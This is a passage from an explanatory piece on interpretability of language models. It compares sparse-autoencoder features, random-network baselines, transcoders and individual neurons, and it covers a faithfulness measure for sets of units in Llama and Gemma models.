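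They also found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained networks, a unit's activity was spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected of more abstract features. In the random networks, units mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled their model's weights. Many of the resulting units responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

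A unit that responds only to "file" is perfectly local by Thorpe's criterion, whether or not the network has learned anything. So the random networks show that readability is poor evidence of learning, not that the learned units are unreadable. An investigator should compare any readability score with the score from a random network.

### Does the code belong to the network?

The observer builds the sparse autoencoder, and the original network runs without it. In the two-neuron example, if a later unit becomes active when $n_1 + n_2$ exceeds 1.5 and makes the model predict more base64, then the network itself uses the base64 direction. If no later unit combines the neurons in this way, the direction may be useful only to the observer.

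Bricken and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses some of their units. The autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, not on their effects, so those effects are an independent check. Removing the Arabic unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing a unit at a high value made the model write text that matched the unit's label. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and found units in it whose activity correlated with that of the Arabic unit (0.91), the DNA unit (0.92) and the base64 unit (0.85).

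Researchers chose these units partly because they were easy to analyse. Klindt and colleagues mention later work in which features were not always the same across models. They suspect that weak autoencoders partly explain this, and would like stronger ones. Bricken and colleagues worried instead that a very powerful method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. They preferred the sparse autoencoder because it is about as simple as one of the network's own layers. They remained agnostic about whether networks really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

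The network also still computes with neurons. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* points out that a feature from an autoencoder typically combines extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace how one feature produces another. A *transcoder* avoids this by replacing the whole feed-forward layer with a wider one in which few units are active. The replacement's steps are simpler to follow, but the original network may get its answer differently.

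### Going back to neurons

Arora and colleagues found that reproducing Llama's choice of verb form took no more neurons than autoencoder features. This is evidence against one argument for learned units, that neurons are a poor starting point for tracing what a model does.

They measured this by holding everything outside a chosen set $C$ at its average activity. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one, the set's *faithfulness* is

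$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every candidate unit held at its average. If the whole model's preference is 4, the set alone gives 3.6 and the averages give 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, holding only the chosen set at its average, after which little of the preference should remain.

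Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons unrelated to how they code. The comparisons used the layer's output instead of the neurons' activities, and they chose the sets with a noisy estimate of each unit's influence. Using the neurons' activities removed most of the gap, and a better estimate of influence removed the rest. The result also held in Gemma 2 models.

If anything, the comparison favored the autoencoders, because it counted their reconstruction error as a unit when the error's influence was large enough. Neurons leave no such error and don't require training a second network. Arora and colleagues therefore want anyone who proposes a new dictionary method to compare it with neurons first.

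But a small set of neurons can still be a distributed code, like the four units for household objects. Arora and colleagues showed that few neurons matter for a given choice, while Bricken and colleagues asked whether a person could tell what each unit meant. Neurons may work just as well as learned units for finding the parts of a model that produce an answer. There is still some reason to prefer learned units for interpreting those parts one at a time, provided that investigators check what the units do in the network and what the dictionary leaves out.
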